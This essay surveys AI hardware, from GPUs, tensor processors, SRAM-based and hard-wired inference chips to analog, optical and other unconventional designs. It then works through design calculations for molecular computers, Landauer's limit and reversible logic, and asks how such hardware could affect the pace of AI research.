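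*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million parameters that learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 18.9% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier system's. Training took five to six days on two gaming cards. If a desktop processor was 12 to 72 times slower than one card, it would have needed between four months and a little over two years. This estimate is rough because both cards and processors had improved since 2009. AlexNet's designers also removed layers to see which ones mattered, an experiment few people would run if each trial took a year.

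A rich company could train large neural networks without GPUs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train one that learned to recognise cats. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described how to train such networks with a few GPUs. GPUs mattered so much because they made these experiments affordable for a university group.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and can beat better ideas that don't. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had described backpropagation, the method of tracing errors back through a network, by the 1960s, and convolutional networks by 1982, but most of the field did not accept deep networks until about three decades later. Hooker mainly blames processors that were good at complicated sequences of instructions but bad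 at matrix multiplication, and also the programming languages AI researchers preferred, LISP and Prolog, which were designed for logic.

Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the chips had few customers, and ordinary processors soon caught up. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a lecture by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who put the yearly growth in processor speed at 52% in the 1980s and 3% by 2018. Ordinary processors would take five and a half years to match a tenfold speed advantage at the 1980s rate, and 78 years at the 2018 rate. A company that designs an unusual chip today therefore has much longer to earn its money back.

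The wrong kind of chip was probably only one cause of the delay. All chips were slow in 1989, when LeCun's small digit reader took three days to train, and nobody had a collection of labelled photographs as large as ImageNet. Hooker, whose essay is partly a position paper, acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

Comparing the Transformer with the LSTM is a better test. If the Transformer had won only because it suits GPUs, its lead should disappear when the two are given equal amounts of arithmetic rather than equal running time. The lead survived in the equal-compute tests by Gundlach's group, so the Transformer probably didn't beat the LSTM mainly because it suits GPUs. This comparison can't rule out a better third design that nobody developed because it ran badly on the available hardware.

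*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion as a neglected rival method. A diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several rounds. GPUs seem unlikely to have held this method back, because refining many words together means more arithmetic for each parameter the chip reads, which GPUs do well.

Capsule networks are a better candidate. Their inventors designed them to recognize rotated objects and keep track of how parts fit together. Hooker cites Barham and Isard's 2019 finding that these networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Anyone can still test a small capsule network on an ordinary processor, so researchers would have noticed a large advantage at small sizes, but not one that appears only in large networks. Some of the most valuable methods seem to show their advantage only at large sizes.

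More often, researchers change an idea until it suits the chip. Removing individual connections from a trained network saves a lot of arithmetic in theory, but a GPU usually processes the whole table of parameters anyway. Mixture-of-experts models also skip most of their parameters, but in large blocks, so the remaining work is still ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs can handle. Many of the largest models now use the mixture-of-experts design.

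### Tensor processors

The most widely used alternative to the GPU is the tensor processor, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Its multipliers form a grid and pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip fetches each number from memory once and uses it many times. Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times the energy efficiency, according to the lecture that Peake cites. Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips.

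These companies train Transformers, just as companies that use GPUs do. This is weak evidence about chip architecture in general, since TPUs and GPUs are good at the same calculation, but it suggests that a chip has to differ from a GPU more than a TPU does to change which ideas researchers pursue.

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom have also designed Jalapeño, a chip for running models. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that development took nine months. Hooker put the development of a new chip at two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), a report from an annual chip conference, says that OpenAI used AI to help design the chip and that it is more efficient than NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. If other companies can work this quickly, they can try designs that would once have been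 too risky.

### Chips that keep the model in fast memory

Memory speed limits how fast a model can write for one user. Cerebras and Groq try to remove this limit by keeping the model's parameters in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor chip itself. SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than a GPU's main memory, so each chip holds little of it.

Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, on these chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the company's standard service. The standard service presumably shares its chips among many users, so the ratio partly reflects how OpenAI runs that service as well as the difference in chips.

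Whole tasks speed up less than text generation does. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that in Cerebras's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. If the model generated text 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went on something else, so even instant text generation would make the tasks only about nine times faster. Cerebras also had the model answer 2,500 exam questions, which took 11 hours, compared with 78 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Because that test compared two different models, it is weak evidence about the chip's speed.

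OpenAI expects the new service to let its staff fit several rounds of experiments into one working day. They now often start a batch in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The speedup is plausible where the wait is for an AI agent to read, write and analyse, but generating text faster will not shorten training runs.

NVIDIA got a similar design through a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. A full rack, called LPX, has 256 chips. Tom's Hardware's report on NVIDIA's talk at *Hot Chips 2026* describes a test in which the independent firm Artificial Analysis measured the rack's speed on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the rack reached 3,431 tokens a second, and the next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours NVIDIA, because the rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the public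 services had other customers. NVIDIA's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second.

The rack could in principle read all of Gemma's parameters more than a million times a second if every chip read its share at once. Delays between chips therefore now limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. A message takes 350 nanoseconds to travel between two LPX chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure for GPUs is 10 microseconds, but it covers a full exchange among eight GPUs, which involves more than one message.

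Memory capacity is the serious weakness. Each LPX chip has about half a gigabyte, compared with 288 gigabytes on NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. Storing a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 2,000 LPX chips, 23 Cerebras wafers or four Rubin GPUs, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. NVIDIA's talk did not cover models of that size.

These chips could still speed up research soon, especially reinforcement learning. An attempt of 40,000 tokens would take 53 seconds at 750 tokens a second, instead of almost six minutes at the B200's ceiling of 114. If generating attempts takes up 70% of the time in each training step, making it 6.6 times faster would make the whole step about two and a half times faster. The model's parameters change after every step, but the chips can load the new ones because SRAM is easy to rewrite.

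### A model built into the chip

Taalas, a Canadian company founded in 2023, builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the chip is read-only memory next to the arithmetic circuits, and a smaller area of SRAM holds the user's conversation. According to heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has about 53 billion transistors.

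In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that Taalas's chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competitor, with a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the test itself, on prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The chip stores each parameter in 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic concedes makes its answers worse than a GPU's. The next version will use a standard 4-bit format.

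凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) puts the speed of Taalas's chip at 48 times that of an NVIDIA GPU, which would mean the GPU produces about 350 tokens a second. A B200 could in theory read an 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 times a second at one byte per parameter, so careful programming might narrow the gap to about 17 times.

The speeds in this section look more similar after adjusting for model size. Multiplying tokens per second by parameter count gives the number of parameters each system processes per second.

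| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Parameters used per second | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 70 billion parameters | 114 | 8 × 10¹² | Calculated ceiling |
| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol, size secret | Up to 750 | Unknown | OpenAI |
| NVIDIA LPX rack | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 3,431 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | Artificial Analysis |
| One Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Taalas |

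The HC1 and the LPX rack perform almost equally on this measure, but the HC1 is a single chip, while Gemma's parameters alone fill about 62 of the rack's chips.

Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. That may be fast enough for a company that expects to sell the same model for a year, but it is much too slow for researchers who change their models every day. The chip also cannot be used for training. Small add-on sets of parameters allow some adjustment to the model, so a laboratory could perhaps use such chips to generate training data or to run research agents based on a finished model.

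AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, bought Taalas in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). 凤凰网 says that AMD wants its GPUs to read prompts while Taalas chips write the answers, and that it aims for the second-generation chip to hold 20 billion parameters. Fifty such chips would hold a trillion-parameter model. In November, it was still unclear how AMD would fit the technology into its other products, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

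### Computing with electric currents

Analog in-memory computing also leaves the parameters where they are, but it uses the memory itself to do the arithmetic. *ROMER* (2026) explains the method. The chip has a grid of wires with a tiny memory device at each crossing, and each device stores a parameter as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. To multiply the table by a list of numbers, the chip applies the numbers as voltages to the rows. The current through each device is voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on their own:

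current from column j = sum over all rows i of (voltage i × conductance i,j).

The grid thus does a whole table of multiplications at once. However, the chip has to convert digital numbers into voltages and then convert the resulting currents back into digital numbers. A grid with 512 rows and 512 columns does about 262,000 multiplications but needs only 1,024 conversions. Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication, but they also collect more electrical noise. As a rule of thumb, each extra bit of precision makes a conversion use two to four times as much energy, so analog chips suit networks that can tolerate imprecise numbers.

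*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that such a chip could run a 7-billion-parameter model on about 0.3 millijoules per token. A B200, which draws about a kilowatt, would use about ten times as much energy per token if a large batch of users kept its arithmetic units fully busy, and thousands of times as much with a single user. But nobody has built the design at that size, and the 0.3-millijoule figure excludes the energy used by the conversions.

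The hardware that exists is much further from running a large model. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a block of memory, made with help from IBM and Micron, that stores 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion parameters would need about 0.2 square metres of silicon, or some 260 chips of the largest size factories can normally print. Taalas's digital HC1, a single chip of about that size, holds 8 billion parameters, or roughly 10 million per square millimetre, but they cannot be rewritten.

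Most tests of analog computing have used small networks, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). The language-model studies it lists used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and looked at ways to make them tolerate noise. *ROMER* extends this work to mixture-of-experts models, using a noise simulation that it checks against a chip. None of these results shows a whole analog system beating a current GPU on a large model at equal quality.

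Training would be even harder, because it changes all of a model's parameters thousands of times, and many of the memory devices wear out and are slow to rewrite. A finished model's parameters stay fixed, but it still adds new numbers to its key-value cache with every token, so the chip has to keep writing those or leave that part of the work to digital circuits.

### Computing with light

An optical processor represents numbers by the strength of light beams. It multiplies a number by dimming its beam, and adds several numbers by sending their beams to the same detector. The answer is ready as soon as the light arrives, and the light loses little energy on the way. The chip still needs converters at its input and output. It also has to load the parameters from memory, so using light does not remove the memory limit.

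Q.ANT, a German company, has shown that complete networks can run on photonic hardware. In June 2026, it ran an image-generating model and a recurrent network on its second-generation processor, according to a company announcement on Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November, it demonstrated a language model that used light for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, according to another announcement there, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. Optical hardware is well suited to Fourier transforms, but an ordinary Transformer doesn't use them, so the company presumably chose or altered a model to suit the chip, which would make this another example of Hooker's lottery.

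The British research agency ARIA plans an independent trial of another design, optical hardware from the company Lumai. It will install the hardware in a laboratory for testing AI inference, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology To Help Power*. A fair test would count the energy used by the lasers, converters and memory, and would run the same model on a current GPU for comparison.

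Light will probably affect AI research sooner by carrying data between electronic chips than by doing arithmetic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents the company's optical processor as a "look-ahead" and says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, describes a Peking University system that uses light to link standard electronic chips, so the hundredfold gain in the headline does not mean that light does the arithmetic a hundred times faster. Better links would still help train large mixture-of-experts models.

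### Neuromorphic, thermodynamic and quantum chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely than conventional chips do. Their artificial neurons have memory beside them and send brief signals only when there is information to pass on, so an inactive neuron uses almost no energy. This saves arithmetic and data movement if most neurons are inactive most of the time. A standard Transformer layer uses nearly every number in its calculation for every token, so engineers have to change the model to get the benefit. Training is also awkward, because backpropagation relies on small, gradual changes, and a signal that is either on or off can't change gradually.

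Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that designers of other chips try to suppress. The circuit fluctuates among many patterns and settles most often in those with low energy, so reading it repeatedly gives random samples from a probability distribution. An older kind of neural network learns by repeated random sampling. Raina and colleagues trained such networks in 2009, when the sampling took days on an ordinary processor. GPUs made it faster, but the field moved to networks that do not need it. If sampling took almost no time or energy, the older kind might be worth trying again, which makes it one of the more interesting candidates for an idea that lost the hardware lottery.

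Quantum computers store information in states that can combine and interfere with one another, which gives them a large advantage on a few problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. They are poorly suited to training language models, because the trillions of words and parameters involved are ordinary data, and loading them into a quantum computer one by one can take as much time as the calculation was meant to save.

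Demonstrations of neuromorphic, optical and analog chips up to 2025 used models far smaller than the leading language models of the time. Peake lists GPUs, tensor processors, Cerebras and Groq as designs that have come into real use, but does not include any of these three types.

### What it takes to switch

A new chip needs software as well as a good design. Raina and his co-authors had to reorganise their learning methods to suit a gaming card's memory. Groq's chips leave out several features that ordinary processors use to deal with delays, so the software must plan every operation in advance, to the exact clock cycle. People have been writing AI software for GPUs for nearly two decades, and a researcher who tries another kind of chip may spend months rebuilding tools that already work on GPUs. Hooker expected this work to grow as chips became more specialised.

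AI agents may now reduce the work of adapting code to a new chip. They can already rewrite training code to run faster on GPUs, and they could do the same for an unfamiliar chip if its maker provides good documentation and a reliable way to test the results. Together with shorter design times, this would make it cheaper to test whether a neglected idea works on hardware that suits it. Chips that depend on new materials would still take much longer, with a lead time that Hooker estimates at 10 to 20 years.

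Chips that keep models in SRAM are the designs most likely to change research in the next few years, because companies already sell them and they reduce the time that reinforcement learning and agents spend generating long sequences of text. Hard-wired chips could follow for models that stay in use for a year or more. Both are designed to run Transformers, the models that GPUs made successful, so they will speed up Transformer research and could make it even harder for other kinds of network to compete.

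## Design calculations for molecular and nanoscale computers

Laboratories have built small analog and optical chips, but nobody has built a molecular computer that could run a useful AI program. Most of the evidence about molecular computers therefore comes from engineers' design calculations. According to these calculations, the machines would do thousands of times more computing per watt than today's AI chips, in far less space, but with a clock no faster than an ordinary processor's. An AI laboratory using them would gain much more in throughput than in serial speed.

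### Drexler's rod logic

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, introduced many readers to the idea of molecular computers. It describes assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by bonding atoms in chosen places. Drexler expected engineers to use them to make much smaller and faster computers. The fastest would be electronic, but the smallest might be mechanical, like Charles Babbage's brass calculating machines but with parts a few atoms wide. A simple mechanical computer would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micrometre. Its signals would travel about 100,000 times slower than electrical ones but only a millionth as far, so Drexler thought it would be faster than the electronic computers of 1986.

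Drexler worked out the details in a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The design, rod logic, represents each bit by the position of a sliding rod about a nanometre wide. A gate works as follows:

1. A clock mechanism pulls on the input rods. A rod that represents a 1 slides a short distance, and a rod that represents a 0 stays where it is.
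2. Each input rod has a knob on it. The rod's position determines whether this knob blocks a knob on the output rod, which crosses the input rods at right angles.
3. The clock pulls on the output rod through a spring. The rod slides if nothing blocks it. Otherwise it stays still and the spring stretches.
4. The output rod acts as an input to the next gates.
5. The clock then releases the rods in reverse order, and the springs return most of their energy.

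Suppose two input rods cross an output rod, and each input rod blocks the output rod unless the input rod has slid, which represents a 1. The output rod can then move only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod counts as 0, this is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates.

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) lists Drexler's figures for an example processor, which nobody knows how to make. It would have a million gates and 10,000 one-bit registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would perform about a billion operations a second on 60 nanowatts, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The H100, a commercially available chip, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Drexler's processor would therefore use roughly 12,000 times less energy per operation. The comparison is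 rough because the H100 is specialised for matrix multiplication and Drexler's design is a general-purpose processor.

### The least heat a computer can produce by erasing a bit

Drexler's register stores a bit by which side of a barrier a tiny ball is on. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, which lets the ball move through both halves of its container, and then pushes in a rod until the ball is confined to one half. Heat keeps the ball moving and hitting the rod, so pushing the rod in takes work.

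A single particle in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

work = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, all of which the machine turns into heat.

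Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that this minimum applies to every device that erases bits. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0, which reduces disorder in the device. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb heat. Experiments published in 2012 and 2016 confirmed the prediction, the later one with magnetic memory bits.

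The H100's energy per FLOP is about 250 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. The possible efficiency gain is smaller than that, because a FLOP usually erases several bits. For example, an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. One joule could then power at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimate that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

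Ordinary transistors will probably always use far more energy than Landauer's limit, because they have to be reliable. If the energy barrier between 0 and 1 were kT ln 2 high, heat would have about an even chance of getting a bit across it at each attempt. The chance falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and at 40 kT it is about 4 in a billion billion. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, therefore assume that each transistor must use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules every time it switches. (They state Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip barely affects their range.) Even a simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Control circuits could raise the number to 3,000.

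Wires use even more energy than transistors. Ho et al. estimate that the arithmetic alone in a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules). Sending a single bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one from main memory takes about 5,000. Shrinking the transistors does little to reduce the energy used by wires, because a wire of a given length stores about the same charge however thin it is.

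From these energy requirements, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. If efficiency grows 30% to 40% a year, chips would reach that level between about 2039 and 2043. Molecular computers would therefore have to compete with silicon chips much more efficient than today's.

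### Logic that can run backwards

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could go below it. Ordinary logic gates do erase information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate with an output of 0. Its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and there is no way to tell which from the output. If all four possible inputs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average.

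A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Fredkin gate, for instance, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first bit through unchanged and swaps the other two if the first is 1. Each combination of outputs comes from exactly one combination of inputs. If the third input is 0, the third output is 1 only when the first two inputs are both 1, so the gate computes AND. The other two outputs preserve the information that an AND gate would discard.

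These leftover bits pile up during a long calculation, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that keeping them had saved. The computer can instead copy the answer and run the calculation backwards, which returns the leftover bits to their starting values. This roughly doubles the computation and takes extra memory, and erasing the copied answer when it is no longer needed still dissipates energy.

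Rod logic is already partly reversible. By Drexler's figures, a gate loses 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, about 1/200 of Landauer's limit, because the springs recover most of the energy. But the registers erase bits, and if all 10,000 reset a billion times a second, they must produce at least 29 nanowatts of heat, about half the processor's total. According to Freitas's book, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has worked on several of these designs, suggested that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but with a slower clock.

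### Links and rotary joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a later design for a complete computer, made from stiff bars and hinges without sliding rods. Its basic part is a four-bar linkage, a hinged frame that can stand upright (0) or lean to the right (1).

Two such frames connected by a bar form a lock. When one frame leans, it tilts the bar so that it is no longer parallel to the sides of the other frame. This jams the other frame, so only one can lean at a time.

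The other part, a balance, is a bar that the clock pushes at its centre. Each end connects to a lock. If the data have locked one end, only the other can move, so the data determine which end the clock moves. Merkle and his co-authors show how to build every standard logic gate from locks and balances, as well as a memory cell and a reversible Fredkin gate.

Hinges could waste much less energy than sliding parts. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated a rotor that turns on carbon bonds and estimated its friction from its random thermal motion. From their results, Merkle and colleagues calculate that a hinge working 100 million times a second would lose 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules each time. A whole lock would lose about ten times as much, which is still only about 1/100,000 of Landauer's limit.

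| Operation | Energy in joules | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | Specifications of an existing chip |
| One 4-bit FLOP on the best possible conventional chip | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Estimate from physics and chip data |
| One operation of Drexler's processor | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Design calculation |
| One 8-bit FLOP at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | Theory, assuming ten erased bits |
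| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | Theory, confirmed by experiments |
| One movement of a molecular lock | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | Calculation from a simulated hinge |

The last figure is the least certain. The simulation covered a single hinge, and hinges close together may interfere with one another, as experiments with molecular rotors on a surface have shown. The clock that drives the machine must also recover almost all the energy it puts in, because losing even a thousandth of it at each step could easily waste more energy than the hinges do.

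A larger version, built with standard methods for making microscopic machines, would have little use in AI. Merkle and his co-authors calculate that these methods could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a silicon square 2.8 centimetres wide, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on a chip of about the same area. Even the molecular lock they drew, which has about 120,000 atoms, occupies about 6,000 cubic nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of Drexler's gate.

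### More processors, not faster ones

On the kilowatt that a B200 draws, 17 billion of Drexler's processors could do 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 3,700 times the B200's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Tightly packed, they would fill one cubic millimetre. Removing a kilowatt of heat from such a small block would be very difficult, even with the coolant that Drexler planned to pump through it at nearly the speed of sound. But engineers could spread the processors through a thousand times that volume, which is still only a cubic centimetre.

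Each processor would run at roughly 1 GHz, taking about a nanosecond per operation. That was impressive when Drexler first wrote about nanocomputers, but it is about half the clock speed of an H100 and about a sixth that of the fastest desktop processors.

Mechanical computers have little room to match the speed of electronic ones. Freitas expects mechanical switches to take at least 50 picoseconds, and thinks electronic ones could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster because electrons are far lighter than atomic nuclei. The forces on moving parts also rise with the square of the clock speed. Merkle and his co-authors calculate a force of 3.6 piconewtons in their lock at 100 MHz, while breaking a carbon bond takes about 6,000 piconewtons. At roughly 4 GHz, the force would be enough to break a single bond. The bars have many bonds, so they might survive, but they would bend long before they broke.

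Saving energy requires an even slower clock. Friction in the hinges grows with speed, so a lock that takes ten times longer to move loses a tenth as much energy. Ten times as many locks, each running at a tenth of the speed, would give the same throughput for a tenth of the power. The most efficient reversible computers would therefore use huge numbers of slow devices working in parallel. They would suit large batches of experiments much better than a long chain of reasoning.

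Small size could still speed up some serial work by shortening the distance that data travels. Freitas estimates that memory made from Drexler's rods could hold about 10 million bits per cubic micrometre. At that density, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would fit beside the processors in less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Sound crosses a millimetre of diamond in about 100 nanoseconds, a hundredth of the delay that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume for an exchange among eight GPUs. A molecular computer might therefore generate text for one user faster than a GPU despite its slower clock, though faster chips that keep the model in SRAM already achieve part of that gain.

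### Devices that exist

Researchers have made a few mechanical parts at this scale. Freitas reports that in 1996 an IBM team in Zurich pushed single carbon-60 molecules along steps on a copper surface with the tip of a microscope, like beads on an abacus. That same year, another group made a reversible mechanical latch, about 50 nanometres in size, that resembled one of Drexler's gates. In both cases, a large laboratory microscope had to move the parts.

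Electronic devices have got much further. In 2019, a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 transistors made with carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide. It ran simple programs at about 1 MHz, over a thousand times slower than an H100's clock. Although the nanotubes were molecular, the transistors made from them were more than a micrometre long. In 2024, a Peking University team built a small tensor processor from 3,000 nanotube transistors. A more advanced version has only been simulated. In the simulations, it ran at 850 MHz and performed about 10¹² operations per joule, close to the H100's efficiency.

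Molecular memory has been less reliable. In 2007, researchers at Caltech and UCLA built a 160,000-bit memory with a density of 10¹¹ bits per square centimetre, using molecules that switch between two shapes. Many of the bits they tested did not work, and the molecules wore out after a few uses.

DNA computers have a different advantage, which is that trillions of molecules can react at once in a test tube. In early experiments, researchers encoded every possible answer to a puzzle, such as every route between several cities, in different DNA strands and then used chemistry to pick out the right one. *Molecular Computing Machines* describes these systems as laboratory-scale computers with molecular parts, because people and equipment did much of the work.

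Later DNA systems run without help once someone has mixed the ingredients. In 2011, Lulu Qian and colleagues at Caltech built a neural network with four artificial neurons from 112 kinds of DNA strand. Strands displaced one another from matching partners, and each displacement released a signal for the next step. The network took about eight hours to give an answer. Qian's group later made DNA networks that recognised simple handwritten digits and, in 2025, one that learned from examples in the test tube. These systems could be useful inside living cells, where ordinary chips can't go, but they are far too slow for AI research.

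Most of these devices came from extending chip-making or chemistry rather than from assemblers. In 1986, Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to spread within ten to fifty years. Forty years later, nobody has a general-purpose assembler. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) came from a workshop where researchers were still comparing ways to begin, including a molecular printer that would place small blocks one at a time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* points out that computers and rockets also existed in theory decades before anyone built a working one, but its author still doubts that the technology is feasible. Few people have tried to build the machines, so the lack of progress doesn't refute Drexler's calculations, though it does make any date for the machines a guess.

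Progress in ordinary chips has also weakened the case for trying to build molecular-scale computers. Opiteck, Goldhaber-Gordon and Ellenbogen (1996) expected electronic computers with molecular-scale parts to be up to 10,000 times denser than the chips of the time. Chip makers have since achieved much of that increase by improving their existing methods.

### Brute force in place of understanding

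If molecular computers did arrive, researchers might be able to build powerful AI without understanding much about intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, made this argument in a 2008 essay on AI and global risks. He thought that the more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand, and that AI has no fixed minimum hardware requirement. Natural selection, the extreme case, produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no understanding. Faster computers would make AI easier to build this way, but would not obviously make it easier to build safely.

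The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected molecular computing to supply far more computing power than the brain has. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that three-dimensional molecular circuits would take over when flat silicon chips stopped improving. He did not rely on brute force alone, since he expected much of the software to come from studying the brain.

Simulating natural selection in full would be impractical even with Drexler's machines. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals in our evolutionary history had done the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A cubic metre of Drexler's processors would do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations a second and use roughly a quarter of the world's electricity. It would need 200,000 years to match that total, and longer if it also had to simulate the animals' surroundings. If each FLOP took 10,000 movements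 of Merkle's locks, a reversible machine could finish in under a year on the same power, but it would contain some 700,000 tonnes of atomically precise parts.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on repeating evolution, though, because a little understanding can save a huge amount of computation. The history of AI since 2012 supports his general claim. Developers trained networks on ever more compute, and the networks gained abilities that the developers could not have programmed by hand and still cannot fully explain. They used conventional chips, so this kind of brute force did not require molecular computers.

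They would also be less useful than one might expect from the raw numbers. In the economic models described earlier, a thousandfold increase in experiment compute speeds up research by a factor of between 1 (no change) and 330. Under the rule of dividing compute evenly between parameters and data, a language model would need about 32 times more text to make good use of a thousand times more training compute. Developers could use some of the extra compute to generate text or for reinforcement learning, but they would have to find out which methods work at that scale. Each round of experiments would still have to wait for the results of the previous one, and the processors would be no faster than today's.

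Software may also have more room to improve than chips. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10¹³ times more efficient before it reaches practical limits, compared with the three-million-fold gain that Landauer's limit leaves for irreversible chips. Both numbers are very uncertain, and reversible computing would raise the hardware limit. Even so, software has the advantage that a laboratory can copy an improved program to all its machines immediately.

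A sudden jump in hardware would nevertheless matter more now than in 1986 or 2008, when laboratories had no program that could have made good use of a million times more computing power. In 2026, laboratories could immediately use it to run many more copies of existing models, including agents that do AI research. If someone discovered a cheap way to make molecular computers next year, AI progress could be very fast for a while.

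That seems unlikely, because the machines would need new materials, factories and software. Hooker estimated that chips made from new materials would take 10 to 20 years, and molecular computers would also need a new way of manufacturing. AI systems are improving much faster than that and already help to design conventional chips. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* proposed building the first assemblers from proteins but noted that biochemists could not yet predict how a protein would fold. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020. Advanced AI will therefore probably come before molecular computers and help people to design them.
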